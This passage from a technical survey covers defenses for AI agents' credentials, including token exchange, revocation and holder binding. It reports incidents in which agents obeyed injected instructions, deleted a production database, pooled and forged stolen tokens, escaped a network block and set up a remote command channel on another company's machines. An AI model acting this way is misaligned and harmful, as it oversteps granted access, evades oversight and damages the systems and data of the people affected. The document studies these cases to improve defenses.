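A stolen refresh token removes most of the benefit of short-lived access tokens, because the thief can exchange it for a new access token every hour until the refresh token expires or is revoked. GitHub's refresh tokens last six months, so if the owner takes ten days to revoke a stolen one, the thief has access for about 9.7 days on average. If each exchange also returns a new refresh token valid for another six months, the thief has access for the full ten days. A broker should therefore withhold the refresh token from the agent's program, even if the program has to handle the access token.

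### Finding leaked credentials sooner

Secret scanners search text for credentials. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a three-stage scanner for agent software. The scanner first looks for more than 40 known patterns, such as the standard opening characters of a provider's API keys. It then measures how random the string is, because real keys look more random than placeholders such as "xxxxxxxx". Finally, it gives less weight to strings in test files and examples.

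Scanning for secrets works best before they spread. Kenney and colleagues recommend scanning chat messages, prompts, notebooks, tool definitions and logs. When the scanner blocks a pasted key, they recommend offering the user a connector instead.

Searching source code can miss keys that appear only on the finished website. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) loaded ten million websites as a browser would and found 1,748 exposed credentials for 14 providers. Scanning the static code would have missed most of them. Of the keys exposed through JavaScript, 62% appeared only in the files that developers' tools had generated for publication. Many stayed exposed for months or years.

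Decoy credentials can reveal a theft that a scanner would miss. The maintainer could place a decoy, like the AWS keys that Dragos sent to AI providers, on the machine where her agent runs. No legitimate task needs it, so any attempt to use it deserves investigation. A decoy might also catch an agent that looks for stronger credentials on its own initiative.

Text and server routes can also serve as decoys. When Anthropic's staff discussed the malicious prompt from the February exercise in an internal chat, somebody realized that other agents read the chat too. They added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that would show whether any agent had picked up the prompt. After its breach, Composio set up fake routes on its servers to trap automated attacks.

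### Revoking a credential everywhere

After someone notices a theft, the service that accepts the token still needs to be told that it is no longer valid. Subramanian and Sengupta describe a trade-off in how the service checks tokens. If it checks them without contacting another system, it responds faster, but revoking a token becomes extremely hard or impossible. If it checks each token with a central server, revocation can take effect at once, but every request takes a little longer. They think the delay is usually worth accepting.

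Expiry matters most for tokens that a service checks by itself, without contacting a central server. If revocation never reaches the service, a stolen 90-day token stays usable for 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Skipping the central check is therefore less risky when tokens are very short-lived.

OpenID Shared Signals is a standard that lets one organization's systems notify another's about security events. If the maintainer's employer closed her account, its identity provider could notify the services and vaults that hold credentials linked to her, and they could cancel those credentials immediately. Ganesan's proposed Agent Authenticator would use the standard. It would destroy an agent's keys when the identity provider revokes access, and it would send a signal if the agent's machine failed an attestation check.

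Shared signals shorten only the delay after somebody discovers the problem. The receiving service must also support them and have a record of which credentials belong to the account. An API key that an employee created separately and pasted into an agent's settings could easily be missed.

### Official guidance and current practice

The most detailed official guidance was written jointly by the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies tell organizations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done, and to revoke any extra rights as soon as a subtask ends. For high-impact actions, they say agents should receive credentials only when they need them.

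The agencies also want a central policy service to check an agent's identity and permissions on every request. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on permissions that its system checked only at startup. After an attacker compromises one of the agent's tools, the agent can still call sensitive account functions. Checking each request would give the company a chance to refuse those calls.

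The agencies recommend that agents present a new cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Most services don't offer this today, and an ordinary bearer token can't provide it. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Anthropic already goes beyond that limit, saying its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service.

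OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, gives similar advice. According to Kenney and colleagues, it says ordinary code should handle privileged operations so that the model never receives the token, and tools should run with the user's own permissions and the narrowest possible scopes. OWASP's list of the main MCP risks has an entry for mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets, including long-lived tokens and secrets kept in a model's memory or logs.

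NIST's work is more general. Its guidance on generative AI describes prompt injection and the harm it can cause in connected systems. Its 2020 zero trust architecture supports checking each request instead of trusting everything inside a company's network. NIST also has a project on the identity and authorization of AI agents.

Many deployments fall well short of this guidance. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a research survey, finds that agent software still handles secrets without standard practices. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 working MCP servers on the internet and recorded what each required from a client.

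| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

OAuth is much more common in Zhou and colleagues' study than in Skverer's survey, but the two are hard to compare because many of the projects in Skverer's survey run on the user's own machine, while Zhou and colleagues counted only servers reachable over the internet. The share of servers with no login requirement may also be less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations. However, one open server exposed more than 5,000 business records, including customers' names and addresses.

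A server that uses OAuth can still issue tokens unsafely. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one. Of these servers, 96.6% had flaws involving the automatic registration of new clients. Some of these flaws could let an attacker register a client and trick a user into approving it, which would give the attacker a new token without having to steal one.

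The 119 servers tested are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, and they are not a random sample. The researchers could test only servers that allowed automatic registration, and had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls, which may be better protected. The flaws also vary in severity. Still, every server tested had at least one flaw, which suggests that many developers have adopted OAuth without implementing all the checks it depends on.

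## Passing access from one agent to another

Keeping a token narrow and short-lived is harder when one agent needs another's help. Suppose the maintainer's personal assistant is an agent with access to all her repositories. She asks it to get issue 12 fixed. The assistant could use a coding agent to write the fix and open one pull request, but the coding agent has no access to GitHub. The assistant could give the coding agent its own token, open the pull request itself using the code it gets back, or obtain a new token that lets the coding agent do only this job.

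| | What GitHub sees | What the maintainer can revoke | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving away the token | The assistant, whichever agent makes the call | Only the shared token, which cuts off both agents | Unclear, because the log does not separate the two agents |
| Making the call for the other agent | The assistant | The assistant's token | The assistant, unless its own records show who asked |
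| Getting a new, narrower token | The coding agent, acting for the maintainer | The coding agent's token alone | The coding agent for the call, and the assistant for delegating the job |

The easiest way for an agent to pass on access is to share its token, as OpenAI's test agents did when they posted credentials on their message board. If an assistant gave its GitHub token to a coding agent, the coding agent could do everything the assistant can do on GitHub until the token expired.

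### The confused deputy

If the assistant makes the call itself, it doesn't have to share its token, but it may use its access for someone who shouldn't have it. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with the example of a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

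An agent with a broad token can be confused in the same way. In the GitHub MCP case, the stranger could not read the user's private repositories, but the agent could, and GitHub checked only the agent's token.

Hardy proposed that the requester supply the permission along with the request. The compiler would then have used the user's own permission to write the user's file, and the attempt to write to the billing file would have failed. Giving an agent a separate token for each task follows the same principle.

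### Why MCP servers may not pass tokens on

An MCP server is often a deputy too, because it calls services such as GitHub for many clients. It might seem safer for the server to forward each client's own token, so that every request carries the right person's permission. This is called token passthrough, and MCP forbids it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons:

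- GitHub may assume that the server has already checked the token, when the server has only forwarded it.
- The server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and GitHub's log may attribute the requests to someone other than the server that sent them.
- Tokens that work at several services defeat the purpose of an audience limit.
- A thief with a stolen token could use the server as a relay for taking data.

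Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires a separate token, issued by GitHub's authorization server, for the MCP server's calls to GitHub.

Confused deputy attacks are still possible with separate tokens. Some MCP servers use a single client identity at the outside service for all their users. Once a user has approved that identity, the service may store the approval and skip the consent prompt next time. An attacker who registers a new client with the MCP server can then get a token in the user's name without the user approving that client. The specification requires such servers to get the user's approval for each new client before contacting the outside service.

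In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) presents the July 2026 revision as a response to past failures involving confused deputies and tokens accepted by the wrong service. In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) had objected that the June 2025 version prohibited passthrough but offered no standard way for a server to log in to the services behind it, so even official servers could not comply. The 2026 text partly addresses this by describing the server as an ordinary OAuth client of the outside service, which helps only where that service supports OAuth.

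### A token exchange, step by step

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to trade one token for another. The new token can name a subject, the person on whose behalf someone is acting, and an actor, the party doing the work. If GitHub supported the standard, the coding agent could get its token like this:

1. The assistant trades its own token for one whose audience is the coding agent. GitHub's servers would reject this new token if anyone tried to use it to change a repository.
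2. The assistant sends the job and the new token to the coding agent.
3. The coding agent sends that token to GitHub's authorization server as the `subject_token`. It adds an `actor_token` that identifies the coding agent, and asks for permission to open one pull request.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for the maintainer. The subject token can name an approved agent in a field called `may_act`.
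5. The authorization server issues a third token, which the coding agent uses at GitHub.

The third token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://github.com",
  "sub": "maintainer",
  "aud": "https://api.github.com",
  "exp": 1796465400,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "pull_request",
    "repository": "project",
    "branch": "fix-12",
    "limit": 1
  }],
  "act": {
    "sub": "coding-agent",
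    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I" }
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is still the maintainer. The outer `act` field names the current actor, and the nested one names the agent that delegated the job. The expiry time (`exp`) is 10:10 UTC on 5 December 2026, and `cnf` holds the fingerprint of the coding agent's key.

A scope is usually a short label for a permission, such as writing pull requests, and can't easily express a limit of one pull request. The example therefore uses `authorization_details`, a newer OAuth field for structured permissions. GitHub would have to define the entries in this field and count the pull requests. It couldn't make the token work only once, because the agent also needs the token to upload its code before opening the pull request.

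The permission should shrink at each step:

| Token | Where it works | What it permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own | GitHub | Changing issues and code in all her repositories | 8 hours |
| The one sent to the coding agent | The coding agent | Asking for access to one repository | 30 minutes |
| The coding agent's | GitHub | Writing to one branch and opening one pull request | 10 minutes |

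The standard doesn't guarantee this. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the token's scope and lifetime but leave the decision to whoever runs the authorization server. The actor token is also optional. Without it, the new token names only the maintainer, which the standard calls impersonation, and GitHub can't distinguish the agent's work from hers.

Revocation is also a weak point because an exchange does not link the old token to the new one. If the maintainer cancels the assistant's token at 10:02, the coding agent's token still works until it expires at 10:10, unless the authorization server has its own way of cancelling both.

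Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but not a chain of several. That conclusion is a little harsh, since nested `act` fields can record a chain of any length, but the standard requires services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. GitHub could therefore use the assistant's name to investigate a bad pull request but not to refuse one.

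Two draft proposals address the gaps. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to name actors across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors through successive exchanges.

### Restricting a token without asking the issuer

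An older design lets an agent narrow its own credential before sharing it, without contacting an authorization server. Researchers, mostly at Google, introduced these credentials in 2014 and called them macaroons. A macaroon is a list of conditions with a signature computed by HMAC, the calculation that AWS also uses to sign requests. Each signature serves as the secret for the next one:

```
s0 = HMAC(root key, "token 4821")
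s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = project")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "action = open pull request")
```

Suppose GitHub gives the assistant a macaroon with the signature `s0`. The assistant adds two conditions, calculates `s2`, and sends the coding agent only the conditions and `s2`. The coding agent can add further conditions in the same way. It can't remove the assistant's second condition, because that would require `s1`, which nobody can feasibly work out from `s2`. GitHub knows the root key, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the request meets every condition.

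Macaroons make it easy to narrow access, but a basic macaroon is still a bearer credential. Anyone who copies the coding agent's version can open the pull request, and GitHub has no record that the assistant shared anything. Cancelling token 4821 would cut off both agents. A macaroon can also require another service to confirm a condition, such as that the holder has logged in as the coding agent. This makes a copy less useful but requires contacting that service.

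Subramanian and Sengupta propose tokens that AI agents can restrict and pass on to other agents. Each token names its recipient. A service that receives a request can trace the chain of grants back to the user and refuse the request if any agent widened the permission or if someone has revoked an earlier grant. In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 budget for a trip, and that agent gives a flight-booking agent a $1,500 budget.

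Checking that $1,500 is less than $5,000 is easy, but other permissions are harder to compare, and the researchers acknowledge that the test depends on the service. Checking each chain separately can also miss the total. If the coordinating agent gave each of its four helpers $1,500, each budget would be smaller than its own $5,000, but together the helpers could spend $6,000.

### Letting a company decide what its agents can reach

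In ordinary OAuth, an employee can connect an agent to another application without her employer's identity provider seeing the connection. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, propose to route the decision through the identity provider, which both applications already trust for logins. The grant in the title is a short-lived signed document that an agent exchanges for an access token. If the maintainer's employer used it, her assistant would reach the code host as follows:

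1. She logs in to the assistant through her employer's identity provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the code host.
3. The identity provider checks the rules that the company's administrators have set. It can refuse or grant less than the assistant requested. If it agrees, it issues the grant.
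4. The assistant logs in to the code host's authorization server with its own client credentials and presents the grant.
5. That server checks the grant's signature, audience and expiry, and that it names the same client that is presenting it. It then applies its own rules and issues an access token.

The maintainer sees no approval screen at the code host. This suits company data, where the employer should usually have the final say, but it removes a chance for her to notice an unexpected request.

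Administrators can use the grant to shut an agent out of many applications from one place, though not always immediately. In the draft's examples, the grant lasts five minutes but the access token lasts 24 hours. If the company blocked the assistant just after the code host issued a 24-hour token, the assistant could keep using it for almost a day unless the code host revoked it.

Ganesan reports that identity providers have adopted the grant for agents and that MCP uses it for company-managed access. But the May 2026 draft recommends the grant only for confidential clients, so a coding agent on a laptop should normally ask the user for approval instead. An agent that needs a second service must get a new grant rather than reuse the old one.

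The draft also has no rules for checking a separate actor, though it allows an actor token in the request. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client might combine a valid statement about the user with an unrelated actor token, which would exaggerate what that actor may do. The client's identity doesn't show which agent is acting, because one application may run many agents. The grant can therefore control which applications the assistant reaches more reliably than it can show which agent made a request.

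### Criticisms of agent-to-agent protocols

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, is a protocol that lets one agent send another a task and receive the result. Each agent publishes a description of its abilities, called an agent card. A2A uses OAuth for access.

Otsuka and colleagues fault A2A for gaps in how it handles token lifetime, scope and user consent. A2A lets agents sign their agent cards so that others can detect tampering, but it leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found weaknesses in how A2A manages agent cards and authenticates agents. It also describes one set of proposed fixes for handling sensitive data as largely conceptual.

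These criticisms identify missing requirements, but they don't show that A2A tokens are always too broad or last too long. A company that uses A2A can still have its authorization server issue ten-minute tokens for a single task. But if the protocol doesn't require that, an agent can't assume its partners have done it. The studies that Anbiaee and colleagues review date from 2025, and Otsuka's assessment is from April 2026, so later A2A releases may have closed some of the gaps.

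MCP's current rules, revised in July 2026, recommend that authorization servers issue short-lived access tokens and require them to replace public clients' refresh tokens. Neither provision ensures that an agent gives another agent less access than it has itself.

### What holder binding adds, and where it stops

With bearer tokens, agents can skip all of these procedures by copying a token into a message. Holder binding makes that much harder. If the coding agent sends its token to a third agent, GitHub will reject the third agent's requests because it can't sign DPoP proofs with the coding agent's key. The third agent has to request its own token, and the authorization server can record the request, grant less access than requested, or refuse.

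This works only if the authorization server also checks who is asking for an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that a server that doesn't authenticate clients lets anyone with a stolen token trade it for others. The thief might then get a new token bound to their own key. Parecki and colleagues' draft requires servers to reject a bound grant that arrives without proof of the right key. It also advises clients to check that the grant contains the key's fingerprint, because an identity provider might ignore the client's proof and issue an unbound grant.

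An agent can still share its access by making calls for someone else. The assistant might agree to close issues for another agent, or the coding agent might follow instructions in a stranger's comment. In both cases, the authorized agent signs the request with its own key. No token format can show who wanted the request sent, because the token and proof identify only the sender. Adding a field for the original requester wouldn't solve this, since the agent would have to fill it in and could leave the stranger out.

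Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do for others. With the token in the example, a coding agent that obeyed a stranger could not read the maintainer's private repositories or close her issues. It could open one pull request, but the stranger could choose the code in it.

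## How much holder binding would have changed these incidents

Holder binding would have made the tokens stolen from Drift much harder to use, provided the thief could not also take the private keys. It would not have helped against the GitHub MCP attack, because the rightful agent sent every request. Its effect on the other incidents depends on who sent the harmful requests, from which machine, and where the key would have been kept.

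### Four kinds of harm

A service that checks binding tests whether the caller can sign with the key named in the token. Whether this check helps depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm | Example | Can the caller produce a valid proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay elsewhere | A stranger finds the triage agent's token in a log and uses it from another computer | No, because the stranger doesn't have the agent's private key |
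| Use from the holder's machine | Malware on the maintainer's laptop sends requests to GitHub | Yes, because the malware can use the key there |
| Forgery | A thief steals GitHub's issuer signing key and makes a new token | Yes, because the thief can name their own key in the token |
| The agent's own misuse | The agent closes two hundred issues, on its own initiative or because a stranger's comment told it to | Yes, because the agent is the rightful holder |

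Binding therefore acts directly only on replay elsewhere.

Holder binding alone would not prevent forgery with a stolen signing key. The fingerprint in a bound token is trustworthy only because the authorization server signed it, so anyone who steals the signing key can forge a token with any fingerprint. A service could keep its own list of approved client keys and reject the rest, but neither DPoP nor mutual TLS requires this.

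A forged token can sometimes work even if the forger doesn't have the signing key. According to OpenAI, an agent sent Artifactory a genuine refresh token on 26 June, along with a fake administrator token whose signature was invalid. Artifactory should have rejected the fake token, but it returned a properly signed administrator token. Holder binding doesn't stop an authorization server from issuing a token with the wrong permissions.

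*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US federal agencies, also treats forged tokens, replay and the loss of a signing key as separate threats with separate remedies. It recommends replacing a signing key at least every 30 days if several customers depend on it, every three months if only one does, and every year if an organization runs the system itself. These schedules probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI, whose agents reused Artifactory's stolen signing key after six days. The chance that a key is replaced in any given six-day period is about 20% on a 30-day schedule and about 2% on a yearly one.

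Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that registering trusted devices or internet addresses can block forged tokens as well as stolen ones. The service checks the request against its own list, which the forger can't change by writing a different token. Malware on the holder's machine is outside the scope of their draft.

### The incidents compared

The table below estimates what four controls would have done in each incident. The verdicts follow these rules:

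- *Stopped*: the requests that caused the harm would have failed.
- *Reduced*: some of those requests would have failed, or the intruder would have had to keep working from the holder's machine.
- *Unchanged*: essentially the same requests would have succeeded.
- An asterisk means that the verdict depends on something nobody has published, such as where a company would have kept its keys.

The comparison favors binding because it assumes every credential could be bound and every service checked the binding. A *copyable key* is one stored in a file or in ordinary memory, where an intruder who can read the token can usually read the key too. A *broker* keeps the credential out of the intruder's reach and adds it to any request to the right service. Rules about what a request may do count as narrower scope, even if a broker enforces them. The last column assumes each token allowed only what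 its task needed and expired after an hour.

| Incident or stage | Copyable key | Non-exportable key | Credential broker | Narrower scope or shorter life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: customers' tokens | Unchanged* | Reduced* | Reduced* | Reduced* |
| Klue: customers' tokens | Unchanged* | Reduced* | Reduced* | Reduced* |
| Nx: developers' credentials | Unchanged | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
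| Shai-Hulud: publishing tokens | Unchanged | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| GitHub MCP: private repositories | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Stopped |
| PocketOS: deleted database | Unchanged* | Unchanged* | Stopped* | Stopped |
| OpenAI agents: shared login used for messages | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| OpenAI agents: 14 user tokens found in public | Stopped* | Stopped | Stopped* | Stopped* |
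| OpenAI agents: Hugging Face credentials copied to the message board | Unchanged* | Stopped | Stopped* | Reduced |
| OpenAI agents: credentials used on Hugging Face's own machines | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reduced |
| OpenAI agents: tokens forged with signing keys | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Binding the token to a non-exportable key helps in six of the eleven rows, while binding it to a copyable key helps in only one. Giving the token a narrower scope or a shorter lifetime helps in nine. These counts are only a rough guide because five rows are stages of one incident and the harm varies greatly between rows.

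#### Drift and Klue

The verdicts for Drift depend on how Salesloft stored its customers' tokens, which it has not explained. One customer told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed a security questionnaire, but the customer didn't know how Salesloft stored the tokens or how the thief got them out. Even copyable keys would have stopped the theft if Salesloft had kept them in a separate system that the thief never reached.

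A non-exportable key would have forced the thief to send requests from inside Drift's systems, or at least sign them there. The verdict is "reduced" rather than "stopped" because the thief had already broken into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran, and so might still have been able to do this.

The program would also have had to identify itself to Salesforce with a non-exportable key. If it had used an ordinary client secret, which the thief might have copied along with the refresh tokens, binding would have changed very little.

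The same reasoning applies to Klue, where the thief's code ran inside the service that used the tokens. That code could probably have requested signatures until Klue shut the servers down the next morning. Short expiry might have prevented the break-in. If Huntress was right that the first credential was a long-dormant one from an abandoned prototype, it would have expired before the thief used it.

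#### Nx and Shai-Hulud

The Nx malware posted stolen credentials publicly, and attackers used some of them days later. Non-exportable keys would have made those copies useless, but would not have stopped the malware from using a developer's access while it ran on the developer's machine.

Ganesan judges the proposed Agent Authenticator more favorably, expecting it to block both Nx and Shai-Hulud. These are also qualitative judgments, and they cover the whole design, not just its hardware keys. For Shai-Hulud, Ganesan relies on credentials that do not work from other machines and on human approval each time someone publishes a package. The approval would probably matter more, because the worm was already on the victim's computer when it found a publishing token and could have published from there.

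#### PocketOS and the message board

Holder binding would have blocked the PocketOS agent's deletion request only if the agent could not use the private key. If the key was available to programs on the machine where the agent found the token, the agent could have signed the request. The extra step might have made it stop and ask, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was inclined to stop. A broker would have helped only if PocketOS had not given the agent a connection for managing web domains.

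The verdict on narrower scope for the message board is based on what happened after OpenAI withdrew the shared login. Agents put their messages in folder names, which required only the access they needed to install packages.

### The closest thing to a test

No published study has measured how much DPoP or mutual TLS reduces the theft of agents' tokens. The nearest evidence comes from Okta, a Drift customer. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) reports that attempts to use a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved IP addresses.

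An address restriction is different from holder binding, but it also blocks replay from elsewhere. Kaplan (2025) found in *The Salesloft Breach* that the thief sent requests through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Those requests did not rely on Drift's own machines, so a check for the right private key would probably have stopped them too. Okta makes the same argument for DPoP, though it sells products that support DPoP.

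Okta was one of hundreds of customers, and the thief had plenty of easier targets. If every customer had blocked the thief, the thief would have had much more reason to work from inside Drift's systems. The failed attempts show that restricting where a token works can stop replay, but they don't show how many thieves would give up if such restrictions were common.

Address restrictions also take work to set up. Okta had to route all its employees through a private network with fixed addresses, and it says many software providers don't offer such restrictions.

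Holder binding has an advantage over network restrictions when an intruder can get onto the approved network. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents used a stolen network key to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network, which got them past the network restrictions on its code repositories. To use a bound token, they would still have needed the matching private key.

### A simple estimate

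The share of harm that binding removes can be written as:

`share removed = f × c × k`

Here *f* is the share of harm that requires replay elsewhere, *c* is the share of services that check binding, and *k* is the share of private keys that a thief can't copy. Strictly, *c* should weight each service by the harm that replay does there, and *k* should count only the keys used at services that check binding.

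Suppose 60% of harm requires replay, half of services check binding, and thieves can't copy 80% of the keys. Binding would then prevent 24% of the harm (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). If a quarter of the thieves it blocks do the same harm from the holder's machine instead, the figure falls to 18%.

These values are invented, and no published data fix any of them. The formula is still useful for seeing what matters most:

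| Assumption changed | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| A quarter of blocked thieves use the holder's machine | 18% |
| Every service checks binding | 48% |
| Only 14% of services check binding | 7% |
| Thieves can't copy 10% of keys, instead of 80% | 3% |

The 14% figure comes from Skverer's survey. Of the MCP servers that clearly used either static secrets or OAuth, about 14% used OAuth. Only those servers could have adopted DPoP without changing their type of credential. Zhou and colleagues found that 51% of the servers that required a credential used OAuth. Both figures are upper limits for *c* among the servers surveyed, because a server can use OAuth and still accept plain bearer tokens.

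Holder binding is further along for browser sessions because Google has turned on Device Bound Session Credentials by default for Workspace customers on Windows, but most tokens that agents use to call services are not browser cookies.

Increasing *c* could also lower *k*. Ackerman and colleagues write that Google may add software keys for devices without secure hardware. This would bind more sessions, but malware could copy some of the keys.

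Google probably has the best data for estimating how well binding works in practice, but it has not published it. Even a precise figure for browser theft would not apply directly to agents, because it would leave out prompt injection and misuse of tokens by the agent itself.

### What binding makes harder

Copied tokens are easy to sell because the buyer doesn't need the victim's computer. The free batch of stolen data that Okta examined was only 7 gigabytes. If all the sessions in it had been bound to non-exportable keys, anyone using them would have needed continuing access to each victim's machine. Some criminals sell such access, but it is harder to deliver than a file, and it ends when the owner removes the malware.

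Even an imperfect defense can disrupt this business for a while. After Google introduced its software defense for Chrome's cookies in 2024, several infostealer families temporarily stopped distribution before criminals began claiming to have bypassed it, according to SpyCloud's *Infostealers bypass new Chrome security feature*.

Binding also ties access to a machine that someone can shut down. Google didn't revoke Drift's email tokens until 28 August, eight days after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the others. If those tokens had been bound to non-exportable keys in Drift's systems, Salesloft could have cut off the thief's access by shutting those systems down, without waiting for each service to revoke its tokens. This would not have stopped a thief who had already obtained a token bound to their own key, or who had prepared signatures in advance for a service that did not use nonces.

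Holder binding also prevents agents from pooling copied tokens. If the 14 Hugging Face tokens on the message board had been bound, the agents that read the board couldn't have used them.

Even with holder binding, the agents could have shared the results of their access. One agent installed a small program on Hugging Face's machines that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. An agent in a separate test run then read those results without connecting to the machines. Binding would not have prevented this, but it would have concentrated the activity on a few machines that Hugging Face could have disconnected.

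Hardware binding can also help distinguish copies of the same agent. Otsuka and colleagues note that without it, there is no way to restrict an agent's identity to one copy. If every copy had its own key, a company could cut off one without stopping the others.

### Intruders on the live machine

The main argument against relying on binding is that intruders will work from the holder's machine instead. The small program that OpenAI's agents installed at Hugging Face shows that this needn't be slow or require constant attention. Once it was running, the agents could send commands from anywhere for Hugging Face's machines to carry out, and a bound token on one of those machines would have worked normally.

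This weakens the case for binding but doesn't refute it. Many thieves never control the holder's machine. The strangers who found the Dragos decoys had only copies of other people's prompts, and anyone who finds a token in a public repository is in a similar position. An intruder who must stay on a live machine also gives the machine's owner more chances to notice. At WorkOS, an employee spotted the intrusion because a connected system was unusually busy.

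The argument applies most strongly to companies that hold tokens for many customers. An intruder who breaks into one of these companies can use thousands of keys, even if the keys never leave the hardware, and may need to control only one live machine to do so.

### Compromised agents

An outsider who steers an agent through prompt injection may get it to reveal its token, as the agents in Comment and Control revealed secrets. If the token is bound, the outsider can't use it without the key. The outsider must instead get the agent to make each harmful request, and loses access when someone stops the agent.

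But the outsider may need only the agent's own requests. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured how much different kinds of token limit the harm from a hijacked agent. The experiment used 128 invented tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments. In each task, the model read material containing an instruction to do something outside that task, such as deleting a file it was supposed to summarize. Five small models, run on local hardware, attempted each task ten times.

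Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and sent exactly the same request to four versions of the service:

1. One accepted a broad bearer token with no limits on actions or data.
2. One required a token limited to the task.
3. One required a limited token with DPoP.
4. One used a limited token and a separate program that checked the rules.

Repeating the same request matters because models don't always make the same choice. If each version had received a new request, a difference in harm might have come from the model rather than the token.

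The models produced 6,374 valid decisions after reading the malicious material. In 2,054 of them (about 32%), the model requested something outside its task. With the broad token, 1,649 of these requests succeeded, and some of the others failed for unrelated reasons. None succeeded with any of the limited tokens, and DPoP did not change the result.

This result is less surprising given that Hagverdiyev defined a harmful request as one outside the task's permissions. A service that correctly enforced those permissions was bound to refuse it. The experiment also did not test DPoP with a broad token. Such a token would almost certainly have allowed the same 1,649 requests, since they all came from the rightful client, which could sign them. Hagverdiyev notes that DPoP protects against other threats, and the test software rejected a stolen token that arrived without its key.

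The experiment shows that narrow permissions don't have to block ordinary work, at least when they are written correctly. The services that required limited tokens refused none of the requests that the tasks permitted. But Hagverdiyev wrote those permissions by hand for simple tasks, and a company would have to write them for thousands of less predictable ones. Narrow permissions also don't prevent all misuse. In an earlier trial, a model paid a legitimate bill twice, and its token permitted both payments.

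*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) makes a more theoretical objection to proof of possession, based on a formal version of the confused deputy problem in which a program has several sources of authority. Binding limits who can present each token but does not ensure that the program chooses the requester's authority when it acts on a request.

The proposed remedy is to require that the authority for each action come from the request that caused it. The criticism of binding as a complete defense is sound, but it matters less for an agent with only one narrow token per task, because that agent has few other sources of authority to choose from. The remedy is also hard to apply to a language model, which may not be able to tell reliably which part of the text it read caused its action.

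### Misaligned agents

A misaligned agent can misuse the tokens its principals gave it without help from an outsider. Holder binding would not prevent this, because the agent is the rightful holder and can use a non-exportable key without copying it.

Binding can still limit which additional credentials such an agent acquires. OpenAI's agents went far beyond their original access by collecting other people's tokens. If those tokens had been bound to keys on other machines, the agents, like any other thief, would have had to break into those machines or find another route.

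If holder binding blocks one route, capable agents may well find another. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents tried to reach the internet, met a network block, and got around it by exploiting Artifactory. Binding the 14 tokens would have stopped the stage that used them, but perhaps not the break-in, since the agents had already shown they would keep looking when one method failed.

A single refusal may work better on an agent that is following a stranger's instruction than on the research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, each model got one more decision after a refusal, and in most cases it either did something permitted or took no action. The rate of these safe decisions ranged from about 54% for one model to 100% for another. The models had no particular reason to persist with the stranger's request.

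Much of the work on agents' credentials doesn't consider misaligned agents separately. Ganesan treats the agent as untrusted, but the design's four named adversaries are someone who controls text the agent reads, malicious code on the same machine, an attacker on the network and a tampered cloud system. None is a misaligned agent that nobody has compromised. Some of the design's protections would still apply to such an agent, especially the requirement that a human approve risky actions.

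Several agents can also misuse their permissions together. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents that use MCP and A2A, would record which agent delegated a task to which. According to its threat model, the protocol does not prevent agents from colluding within their existing permissions. The record could help investigators afterwards, but each request would be valid when the service received it.

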